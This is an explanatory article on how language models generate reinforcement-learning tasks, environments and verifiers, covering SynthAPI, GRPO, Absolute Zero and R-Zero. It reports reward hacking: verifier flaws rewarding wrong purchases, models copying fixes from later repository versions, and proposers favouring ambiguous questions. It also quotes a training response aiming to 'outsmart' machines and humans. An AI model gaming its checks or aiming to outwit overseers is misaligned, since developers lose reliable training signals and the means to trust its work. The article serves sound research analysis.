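# Automated Generation of Training Tasks and Environments by Language Models

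## What a training task consists of and which parts a model can generate

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it after the model has learned to predict text. At first, the tasks were mostly mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. Developers have since added work in simulated software. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in this field for the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter, describe clones of Airbnb and Excel in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing or build a pivot table. People wrote most such tasks and the software around them, but a growing share now comes from language models, which can invent the task, program the software and write the check that decides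 whether an attempt succeeded.

### Buying a red mug

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) explains SynthAPI, a system built at Apple in which a language model writes both the apps and the tasks, using the example instruction "buy a red mug" in a simulated shopping app. Besides the instruction, the task needs starting data, which must include a red mug in the product list and an account for the buyer, and preferably also other mugs and old orders to search through. It needs tools, which in this case are Python functions that search products or create an order. A verifier, also a Python function, compares the database before and after the attempt and returns true or false. The last part is an oracle solution, a short program that buys the mug to show that the purchase is possible.

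A person, a fixed program or a language model can supply nearly every one of these parts.

| Part | A person can | A fixed program can | A language model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | type the request | fill a template with a colour and a product | write new requests from a list of the app's functions |
| Starting data | enter products and accounts | draw random records within set ranges | write the mug, the account and plausible distractors |
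| Tools | program the shop | at most wrap functions that already exist | write the functions from a description of the data |
| Verifier | write a test for the task | compare the result with a value computed from the template | write a test from the instruction and the tools |
| Oracle solution | solve the task by hand | run a known algorithm | write a script with a full view of the database |

The environment is the shop, including its tools and the rules by which they change the data. A task is one instruction in that shop, together with a starting state and a verifier. The starting data depend on both, since the environment determines what kinds of records can exist and the task specifies the actual records. One shop can therefore support many tasks, such as returning a kettle or applying a discount code. According to Barber and Denain, a simulated spreadsheet might support hundreds of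 tasks, while a coding environment often has just one, because preparing a code repository is relatively cheap. They add that people in the industry use the terms loosely, and some call a single software container with one task in it an "environment".

In SynthAPI, people chose eight categories of app (such as shopping, music and finance), wrote the prompts, and restricted all tools to four basic database operations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated everything else. For each app, it listed what a user can do, defined the data types and programmed the functions. For each task, it then wrote the instruction, the verifier, the starting data and the oracle solution, in that order. This produced 64 apps with 10,472 functions, and 458,752 tasks, counting the same instruction with different starting data as separate tasks.

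A fixed program then decides which tasks stay. If D is the starting database, v the verifier and π the oracle solution, a task has to satisfy

v(D) = 0 and v(D after running π) = 1.

The verifier must reject the untouched shop and accept the shop after the oracle's purchase. This requirement removes tasks in which the buyer already owns the mug, tasks in which no red mug is on sale, and tasks whose verifier never accepts anything. It doesn't catch verifier errors that have no effect on these two results. Suppose the verifier checks only that there is a new order containing a mug of any colour. It rejects the untouched shop, which has no such order, and accepts the shop after the oracle buys a red mug, so the task enters the training set. A model that orders a blue mug will then earn full reward.

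The oracle shows that a successful sequence of actions exists, but not that the model under training could discover it from what the tools reveal. Whoever writes the oracle can see the entire database and put the mug's identifier straight into the script, whereas the model has to find the mug by searching.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program determines the score by comparing an answer with a reference, running tests or inspecting a database. Earlier methods took the score from a second network trained to imitate human ratings. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) say the term came from the Tülu 3 training recipe and became popular through the model DeepSeek-R1.

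In one round of training on the mug task, the solver (the model being trained) receives the instruction and makes several separate attempts, or rollouts, each in a fresh copy of the shop. At the end of each rollout, the verifier returns a reward of 1 or 0, without anyone reading the attempt. The training algorithm converts these rewards into weights, one per rollout, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the text and actions in positively weighted rollouts more probable and those in negatively weighted rollouts less probable. Training then moves to the next task.

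A widely used rule for the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It measures each rollout against the others on the same task:

weight = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. Eight rollouts give these values:

| Accepted out of 8 | Weight of an accepted rollout | Weight of a rejected rollout | Size factor of the update |
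|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is 0 and the task does not change the model. The last column follows a formula that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves for right-or-wrong rewards. When k of G rollouts are accepted, the update is a contrast between the accepted and the rejected rollouts, multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. This factor is largest when half the rollouts are accepted.

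Such silent groups are common. If the solver completes a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a task with a 5 per cent success rate and a group of eight, that is about 66 per cent. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded pass rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44 per cent of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17 per cent with groups of 64. Tool-calling tasks also produce silent groups, which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls "zero-variance prompts". DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples replacements, which requires extra rollouts.

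The effect of this waste on the final model is less certain. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance across training checkpoints. But a weaker model also fails more problems outright, so the correlation alone does not show which causes the other.

A pass rate of zero is also a problem for anyone who generates tasks, because the task may be hard or impossible. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that he would want someone to have solved such a task independently before trusting it. An oracle solution is an automated substitute for that independent solution.

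The table also shows why a single wrong verdict can matter. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rare accepted rollout gets a very large weight even when the model reached it by chance. If seven attempts to buy the red mug fail and the eighth buys a blue one but passes because the verifier ignores colour, the eighth attempt gets the weight of 2.65.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

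A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, such as a patch that passes the available tests but leaves a bug in place. A false negative is a correct attempt that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a verifier that compares answers as strings and so rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns the two errors separate rates because a verifier can be prone to one and rarely make the other.

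Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the verifier or the environment without doing the intended task. A false positive may be an accident that never recurs, whereas a reward hack is a way of earning reward that training reinforces. The flaw can be entirely in the environment. Barber and Denain mention models that, when asked to fix a bug in a code repository, looked up later versions of the repository that already contained the fix. The tests passed and the fix was presumably correct, but the models had copied it from an answer the environment let them access.

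Some verifiers run a deterministic check, such as a test suite or a comparison of databases, and others rely on a judgment, usually by a second language model with a list of criteria. Zhang (2026), in the overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, calls the first kind cheap, objective and hard to game. The last claim is too strong as a general rule, because a check that runs the same way every time can still test for the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems.

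### How much of the work the model takes over

In the most limited form of automation, a language model proposes tasks inside an existing environment whose checking method people already trust. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), for instance, one model both proposes and solves coding tasks, while a program executor does the checking. Such a proposer can produce dull, repetitive or impossible tasks, but it does not decide whether an attempt succeeds.

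A model that builds the environment also writes the tools and the data, so it can make mistakes in those too. A checkout function might sell mugs that are out of stock, and a solver trained on it would learn rules that don't hold in real shops. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that "everyone" has a model write a clone of some website, and that the result is buggy and useless for training.

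Having a model write the verifier delegates the most to it, because the verifier defines success. If the verifier is flawed, it rewards the wrong behaviour, and the training algorithm then strengthens that behaviour. A flawed tool, by contrast, makes the environment, such as a simulated shop, behave oddly.

A model can do some of these kinds of work without doing the others. For example, it can plant a bug in a real code repository and use tests written by the project's programmers to check the fix, so that only the task is generated. It can also write new verifiers for an app that people built. SynthAPI automates all of the work. Zhang observes that all such designs face a trade-off, because good tasks take careful construction when success is easy to check, as with the final state of a database, and success is hard to check when tasks are easy to pose, as with "explain this outage".

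### Procedural generation from hand-written rules

Programs can generate unlimited training tasks without a language model. In procedural generation, a person writes the rules for one kind of task, and a program draws random instances from them. The library *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) contains over 100 such generators, each with a verifier. One fills a square grid with random digits and asks for them in spiral order, clockwise from the top left corner. The program also computes and stores the correct sequence. A parameter sets the grid size, which ranges from 2 to 10 rows in the easy configuration and from 25 to 50 in the hard one. Another generator writes puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and can rename them "sages" and "fools" without changing the logic.

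The solution and the check thus come from an algorithm that a person wrote and others can inspect. Such algorithms can produce unlimited instances, but only of the kinds of task that people have written generators for. For a task such as buying a red mug, a person would first have to program a shop. Stojanovski and colleagues say that procedural generators struggle with tasks that demand extensive domain knowledge or an unstructured answer, and their library covers only single-turn text tasks. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to images, with 520 visual environments, and lists several other text collections that followed the same principle.

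Hand-written rules can contain mistakes too. The sample puzzle that Stojanovski and colleagues print from their shortest-path generator includes an instruction to output a sequence of directions and, a few lines later, another to find the length of the path. The stored answer is "up right right", so a solver that replied "3" would follow the second instruction but not match the answer. Every puzzle from that template would contain the same contradiction. A person can fix it by correcting the template once, but errors that a language model makes separately in each of thousands of tasks have no single source to correct.

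Training on these artificial puzzles seems to improve performance on other tasks, though the size of the effect is hard to measure. After training on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5 to 58.2 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after similar training, rose only from 45.1 to 46.2. Part of the Qwen gain may come from ability that almost any reward would have brought out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a subset of the same benchmark, while Llama models gained little or got worse.

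### Replacement or reproduction

A language model removes the limit on kinds of task, since it can write a simulated shop, bank and music player in an afternoon. But the rules of these environments no longer come from an independent author. It is still unclear whether tasks made this way can replace hand-built environments or whether they reproduce the model's omissions and errors.

There is early evidence for replacement. A 9-billion-parameter model that Szot and colleagues trained on SynthAPI tasks improved from 26.4 to 77.0 per cent on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps from another research group. The model learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, which the verifiers selected, rather than by reinforcement learning, so some of the gain is due to the stronger model. The colour-blind verifier is evidence against replacement. It passed every automatic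 check because one model had written both the test and the solution. Omissions are even harder to catch. If a model leaves gift cards out when it designs a shop, no filter applied to the finished tasks will detect that they are missing.

Companies that train models buy environments from outside suppliers, typically at $200 to $2,000 a task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Companies could avoid much of this spending if language models could write tasks that meet this standard, but training on tasks that fall short would waste the training budget by reinforcing the wrong behaviour.

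## Self-play in which a program executor checks the tasks

When a language model proposes tasks and existing software checks the answers, that software is often the Python interpreter. The model writes a program, and running it gives the correct answer to any question about what it returns. Researchers call this training self-play, after game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. With language models, the same model usually both proposes and solves the tasks.

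### Puzzles that contain their own verifier

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, built an early system of this kind around programming puzzles. A puzzle is a Python function f that returns true or false. A solution is a second function g whose output makes f return true:

f(g(x), x) = True,

where x stands for any further inputs. In one generated puzzle, f checks whether c + 50000 equals 174653, and the solution returns 174653 − 50000. Since f is both the task and its verifier, the two cannot disagree.

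Each round began with a prompt that listed some of 155 puzzles from an existing collection, without solutions, and the model continued the list with new ones. A program removed duplicates, puzzles that Python could not parse and puzzles with trivial answers, such as a whole number between −10 and 100. This removed about half the puzzles. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and the interpreter ran every attempt with a time limit of one second. The researchers kept the shortest correct solutions, up to eight per puzzle, and trained the model to imitate them. Failed attempts had no effect on the model, unlike in reinforcement learning.

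GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model that is small by current standards, was tested on 228 other puzzles from the same collection. It at first solved 7.5 per cent of them within 100 attempts, and 20.6 per cent after training on a million of its own checked puzzle-solution pairs. When it was trained instead on a million pairs from Codex, a larger OpenAI model, it solved 38.2 per cent if the interpreter had checked the solutions and 21.5 per cent if it hadn't. Checking therefore added 16.7 points, more than the 14-point gain from training on unchecked pairs.

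A second round of generation, with 40 times as many pairs as the first, improved the models only slightly. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped there because of the cost. Their method did not reward the proposer for writing harder puzzles as the solver improved. The researchers wanted new puzzles to resemble the old ones, since the test puzzles came from the same source as the old ones.

### Three tasks from one program

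*Absolute Zero* used no existing puzzles and rewarded the proposer as well as the solver. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), builds all its tasks from triplets (p, i, o), where p is a Python program, i is an input and o = p(i) is the output. AZR creates a task by hiding one element of a triplet.

| Task type | The solver sees | The solver supplies | The executor accepts an answer that |
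|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | program and input | the output | equals the recorded output |
| Abduction | program and output | an input | leads the program to the recorded output |
| Induction | half of a set of input-output pairs, and a message | a program | reproduces every pair, including the hidden ones |

One induction task in the paper starts from a program that replaces each number in a list (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, 4 stays 4) and adds up the results. The proposer wrote ten inputs, and the interpreter computed the outputs. The first five pairs are [0] → 2, [1, 2, 3] → 4, [4, 1] → 7, [2, 1, 0] → 6 and [3, 0, 2, 4] → 7. A solver who guesses that the program adds up replaced numbers has five equations in five unknowns, with exactly one solution. Without that guess, infinitely many programs fit the five pairs. The message is meant to narrow the choice, but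 here it contains only the input and output types and an instruction to find the rule. A solver that has merely written a lookup table for the visible pairs will fail on the hidden ones.

### Why a task can be easier to make than to solve

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and an input. The interpreter computes the output, so a model can set itself a task that it cannot yet do. For example, a loop that updates three variables 40 times takes a few lines to write, but a solver without an interpreter must track all 40 updates to predict the result.

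Abduction can widen the gap, since running a program forwards is often much easier than running it backwards. Suppose a program multiplies two whole numbers, and the proposer chooses 89 and 97. The interpreter returns 8,633 at once, but a solver that sees only the program and 8,633 has to search for factors. If the numbers are very large primes, no known method can find them from their product in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. Checking an answer is still easy, because the executor only has to run the program on it.

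The example works only if the program rules out shortcuts. If it accepts any two whole numbers, the solver can answer 1 and 8,633 without searching. The proposer would have to add a condition, such as returning 0 when either number is 1. The task's difficulty depends on the program as written, not on what the proposer intended.

AZR forbids the Python modules hashlib and bcrypt, which compute functions designed to be practically impossible to invert. *Absolute Zero* presents the list of forbidden modules as a safety measure, but the ban also removes the easiest way to write abduction tasks that are too hard to solve.

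### From a proposal to an update

AZR starts from one hand-written triplet, whose function returns its input. Before any training, the base model uses this triplet as an example to write more, until it has four batches' worth. AZR stores them in buffers, one for each task type. From then on, every prompt for a deduction or abduction task gives the proposer six stored triplets and an instruction to write something different. For induction, the proposer receives a stored program and writes new inputs and a message. Every valid task enters a buffer, even if it earns no reward. When the proposer produces too few valid tasks to fill a batch, AZR fills the rest from the buffers.

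A proposal has to pass three checks:

1. The program runs on the input without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of the forbidden modules, which include those for random numbers, dates and system access.
3. It gives the same output twice.

AZR's third check runs each program only twice to save computation, though no finite number of runs can prove that a program is deterministic. In the published code, both runs take place in the same Python session. This leaves a small gap, because a program that converts a set of words into a list can return one order throughout a session and a different order in the next. Such a program passes the check, but its recorded answer depends on the session that produced it.

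The solver then attempts the valid tasks, and the executor scores its answers. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5, and a badly formatted answer scores −1. A proposal that fails the validity checks also counts as badly formatted, so the proposer gets −1 for a broken program but 0 for an unsolvable task.

A single update then trains the shared model in both roles. GRPO's formula sets the weight of each response, but a group contains all responses with the same role and task type. Two roles and three task types make six groups of 64 responses each. A failure on an impossible task therefore counts against the solver, because it is compared with the solver's results on other tasks. Under GRPO it would have no effect, because it would be compared only with other failures on the same task.

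### The reward for the proposer

The proposer receives a learnability reward, meaning a reward for tasks that the solver sometimes, but not always, completes. AZR estimates the pass rate s from eight rollouts and sets

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

| Successes in 8 rollouts | Pass rate | Reward for the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
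| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* describes this reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for a task that the solver completes once in eight attempts, and zero for a task that it never completes.

Chance makes the description more accurate than the table suggests. The proposer can influence how hard a task is, but not how many of the eight rollouts happen to succeed. If each rollout succeeds with probability q, the average reward is

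(1 − q) − (1 − q)^8.

This average is highest, at about 0.65, when q is about 26 per cent. A task with a 1 per cent success rate averages only 0.07 because all eight rollouts usually fail, and a task with a 50 per cent rate averages 0.50. The best success rate depends on the number of rollouts, and would be about 6 per cent with 64 rollouts instead of eight.

The proposer can earn the same reward for a task on which the solver guesses as for one the solver is beginning to master. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and return the remainder after division by four. A solver that can't follow the calculation and guesses a number from 0 to 3 will be right about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that gives the proposer the highest reward. In principle, a proposer could collect high rewards for such tasks while the solver learned nothing from them.

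### The results of 2025

*Absolute Zero* reports its main result for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code. After self-play, which included no mathematics problems, the model's average over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable model trained on tasks from people, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems.

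The two models had different starting points, however, because Open-Reasoner-Zero grew out of the general Qwen2.5-7B rather than the coder. Grouping the published scores by starting model gives a less favourable picture:

| Starting model | Before training | After AZR | Best result with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

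Human data did better in two of the three cases. Self-play did better in the first row, but the competing model there had trained only on coding problems, which put it at a disadvantage in mathematics. The benchmarks are also coarse. Two of the nine are editions of the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and one more solved AIME problem raises the overall average by almost 0.3 points.

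The gains from random rewards in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that part of the Qwen models' improvement may have little to do with the tasks. The smaller gain on Llama fits that explanation, but it also fits the explanation in *Absolute Zero* that stronger models benefit more from self-play. Among the Qwen coder models, the gain grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

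These models are small by 2026 standards, and their scores matter now mainly as evidence that tasks without human authors could come close to human-written ones. People still chose the three task types and wrote the prompts and validity checks, and the environment was Python, which people had built long before. The "zero" in the title refers only to training tasks, since the Qwen models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

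### How much the proposer's training contributes

AZR can also run without rewarding the proposer. The current model still writes the tasks but is trained only on solving them. With the general Qwen2.5-7B, this variant scored 45.4, against 46.8 for the full system, so most of the improvement over the starting score of 39.8 did not depend on training the proposer. Removing the stored examples from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8. *Absolute Zero* suggests that the examples make the tasks more varied.

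In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) retrained AZR on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models and measured their entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word or symbol. Entropy fell in both models, which makes repeated attempts at a task more alike and leaves fewer alternatives to select from in training. In the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy stayed higher when the proposer received no updates, probably because the full system trains the same parameters for two roles at once. The proposer's outputs always had higher entropy than the solver's.

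The proposer learned to write harder tasks. Chae and colleagues gave 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training to two models, the finished AZR model and its untrained base, and both solved fewer of the later tasks. This evidence does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the proposer is "the critical component", since leaving it untrained in the original experiment lowered the score by only 1.4 points. They also tried to improve the proposer's reward by making it highest for tasks with a pass rate of one half, but this slightly lowered accuracy.

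The researchers also tested whether self-play teaches a model anything it could not do before. The trained models solved more benchmark problems than the base models when given few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base models solved slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly increased how often the models produced correct solutions that the base models could already produce occasionally.

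Chae and colleagues add a mathematical argument for such a limit. Each update multiplies the probability of a sampled answer by some weight, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, and for very small probabilities the argument only limits growth to a constant factor per update. If that factor were 1.02, an answer could still become about 20,000 times as probable over AZR's 500 training steps. The argument also treats every task separately, but training a network on one task changes its behaviour on others. The measurements are therefore better evidence of a limit than the mathematical argument.

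### Self-play from random initialization

AZR starts from a model trained on human text, so its results can't show how much self-play achieves alone. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts instead with two small networks whose parameters are random. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations. An executor runs each program, which prints a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.

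Every string of instructions is a valid program in this language, so no proposal can fail. The learner practises predicting whatever the program prints, so there is also no answer to mark as right or wrong. The only difficulty is choosing programs that are worth running.

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. They rejected the idea because a program can print random bytes, which stay hard forever and teach nothing. Their final reward measures whether a sequence continues what the learner has recently been able to learn:

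reward = |g · (P Δ)|.

Here g is the gradient of the learner's error on the sequence, which is the direction of parameter change that would affect that error most. Δ is how far the learner's parameters have moved since the halfway point of its training so far, and P rescales each parameter according to the optimizer's records. If the learner has mastered a sequence, g is close to zero. Random bytes produce a large g, but it points in no consistent direction and so has little in common with Δ. The reward is high when the learner still makes errors on a sequence and correcting them would change its parameters in the same ways as recent learning.

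Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, music, speech and other data that it had never trained on. For a learner with one million parameters, the error on web text was 5.34 bits per byte. Uniform guessing gives an error of 8 bits per byte, and a learner trained on randomly chosen programs reached only 7.75. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in each batch, the error rose to 5.96. Choosing programs according to the learner's progress therefore reduced the error more than training on an unlimited supply of random programs did.

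By round 512, generators had found programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million randomly drawn programs, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds.

Larger models and longer training reduced the error along a regular curve,

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

in which C is the amount of computation and E is the error that would remain however much of it one used. For web text, b was 0.123, compared with published values of 0.048 to 0.099 for models trained on text. A larger b means a faster approach to the floor E, but the floor itself can be high. A learner that has seen only the output of abstract programs has no way to find out which words exist in English or what happened in 1815.

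For comparison, the researchers trained models on sequences from random grammars, a hand-designed source of data whose nested structure resembles that of language. The grammars gave better results than self-play on text and code, where their designers' assumptions suited the data, but self-play gave better results on images, music and speech.

Self-play also reduced the data needed for later training. A model with 24 million parameters needed 320 million units of environmental-sound data to converge when it started from a self-play checkpoint, compared with 496 million from random parameters. These counts exclude the computation spent on self-play, and the difference in error had shrunk considerably by the end. All models had fewer than 25 million parameters. The learner never trained on natural data during self-play, but the researchers used its error on text and DNA to choose settings such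 as the learning rate.

### What a correct answer guarantees

In AZR, the executor guarantees that an accepted answer is right for the program in question, but not that the program matches the task the proposer described. In one abduction proposal printed in *Absolute Zero*, the solver is supposed to recover a jumbled list from a matrix built out of it, but the program uses only the list's length, never its contents. The recorded output comes from a list of 20 items, so any 20 items would be a correct answer. The task still passes every validity check, and it may even teach something about reading code.

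In deduction and abduction such a mismatch is harmless, because the solver sees the program itself. Induction is more vulnerable because the solver sees a message in ordinary language, and AZR does not constrain its content. Suppose the task in the message is to find the number of days in February of a given year, but the proposer's program returns 29 for every year divisible by four. The program is wrong for 1900, which was not a leap year. If 1900 is among the hidden inputs, a solver that writes the correct calendar rule fails, and this is a false negative even though the executor worked as designed.

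A model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in its code and in the tests it then writes for that code. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), which plants misreadings of task descriptions in a self-play loop to see whether training removes them, cites a measurement of this effect. Tests written after the code caught 14 per cent of its faults, compared with 25 per cent for independently written tests, because the faults carry over into the tests.

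The executor also has no access to the reasoning before an answer. During training with Llama-3.1-8B, one response included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". *Absolute Zero* calls this an "uh-oh moment" and says that self-improving systems of this kind still need oversight. A single response doesn't show that self-play caused the remark, but nothing in the reward discouraged it.

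The executor also cannot check whether a task is worth learning or resembles real work. For example, few people need a model to predict a function's output when it could run the function instead. The benchmark gains show that such exercises can help with ordinary coding and mathematics, but the exercises don't involve customers, documents or software that has been developed over time.

Other systems apply the same principle to tasks closer to practical use than Python programs. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to environments that include the simulated apps of AppWorld. No person writes the training tasks, and a program checks each attempt against a reference state of the environment. An interactive proposer produced better solvers than one that wrote each task in a single step, and one of the four reported scores rose from 4.8 to 24.7. This design requires an existing environment,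 whose rules determine which tasks the proposer can set.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026) does something similar for questions about videos. A program generates each video, and its execution record contains what happened and when. Training therefore needs neither a model as judge nor a majority vote. The proposer rephrases questions about these events and writes the answer options. A program filters its proposals, because the wording can be ambiguous or give away the answer even when the record of events is exact.

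## Self-play in which the model's own votes or judgments supply the answers

A Python interpreter can determine what a program returns, but it can't answer a question written in ordinary language. Some self-play systems therefore use the model, instead of the code executor in *Absolute Zero*, to supply the answers as well as the questions. Usually the model votes by answering the same question several times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct without any outside check.

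### How R-Zero turns votes into answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built the system that most later work of this kind modifies. It starts from two copies of one base model, a proposer (which they call the Challenger) and a solver, and trains them in turn. While the proposer trains, the solver's parameters stay fixed. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times. If p is the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer receives

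reward = 1 − 2·|p − 1/2|.

The proposer then stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

| Votes for the most common answer, out of 10 | Reward for the proposer | Does the question reach the solver's training set? |
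|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | no |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | 0.6 | yes |
| 9 | 0.2 | no |
| 10 | 0 | no |

An answer can count as "correct" with only three votes, provided that no other answer gets more. The value p, which Huang and colleagues call the solver's "empirical accuracy", measures only agreement, and the loop never compares an answer with the truth.

R-Zero applies a repetition penalty to questions that resemble others in the same batch. It groups questions with overlapping wording, which it measures with BLEU, a machine-translation metric based on shared word sequences. It then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in the group.

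The solver improves in the first rounds. With Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 in three rounds, while Absolute Zero reached 46.4 from the same model. With an untrained proposer, the solver reached 45.0. Training the proposer mattered less with the 8-billion-parameter version, where the score rose from 48.6 to 52.1 without it and to 53.7 with it.

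Longer training reversed the gains at every model size Huang and colleagues tried. The 0.6-billion-parameter model performed best after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three.

### A majority that is wrong

Suppose the proposer asks, "A shop raises a price by 20 per cent, then lowers the new price by 20 per cent. By what percentage does the final price differ from the original?" The correct answer is 4, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. But six of the solver's ten answers are 0, as if the two changes cancelled out. Three are 4, and one is 40.

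The majority share is 0.6, so the proposer's reward is 0.8 and the question passes the filter with the pseudo-label 0. If the solver's training attempts split the same way, GRPO gives each wrong answer of 0 a weight of +0.82 and each correct answer a weight of −1.22. Training makes the mistake more common, and may also make the model more likely to cancel percentages in other questions. Once eight or more answers out of ten are 0, the filter discards the question as too easy. The model keeps the error, and training no longer includes the question that could have exposed it.

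Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If half the answers are correct and the rest are all different, the correct one wins easily. If the wrong answers are all the same, chance decides the vote when the split is even, which is also when the proposer's reward is highest. With nine independent votes and only two possible answers, a solver that is right 60 per cent of the time produces a correct majority 73 per cent of the time, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time does so 27 per cent of the time.

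The labels did get worse in practice. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third, when checked against a much stronger model. Harder questions would explain some of this drop, but they can hardly explain the result in *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which continued the loop for ten rounds. By round ten, the solver's majority answer matched the reference answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 2.06 per cent of a sample of questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had judged valid.

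Voting doesn't always lead to decline. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which takes its questions from an existing unlabelled pool, reports that pseudo-labels became more accurate from round to round. Decline can also occur without a model-written curriculum. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a small image-and-text model that became less accurate when trained on the consensus of seven attempts. The researchers suspect that its attempts were too alike, so the consensus repeated early mistakes, but they did not test this explanation.

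### Questions that split the vote for the wrong reason

The proposer's reward depends on disagreement among the solver's answers, and an easy question can cause disagreement if it is ambiguous. "How many whole numbers are there between 3 and 9?" has the answer 5 if the endpoints don't count and 7 if they do. If the solver's answers split evenly between the two readings, the proposer gets the maximum reward. Training then teaches the solver whichever reading got more votes.

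Questions with missing information can also get a high reward. If a question asks how fast a second train must go to catch the first within three hours, but doesn't say when the second train left, the solver has to assume a departure time, and its answers will vary with that assumption. A proposer can learn to leave out conditions because such questions get more reward, even if nothing in the model resembles a plan to cheat.

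Huang and colleagues expected their filter to remove many bad questions, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. When they removed the filter, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 47.4, and an average over general-knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter also removes questions with high agreement, which tend to be clear.

The second effect was stronger in the experiments of Li, Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5 per cent of a sample of questions valid in round one and 39.5 per cent in round five. Of the questions that passed the filter in round five, only 27.6 per cent were valid. The most common flaws in a larger set of filtered questions were contradictions, lack of a solution, and ambiguity.

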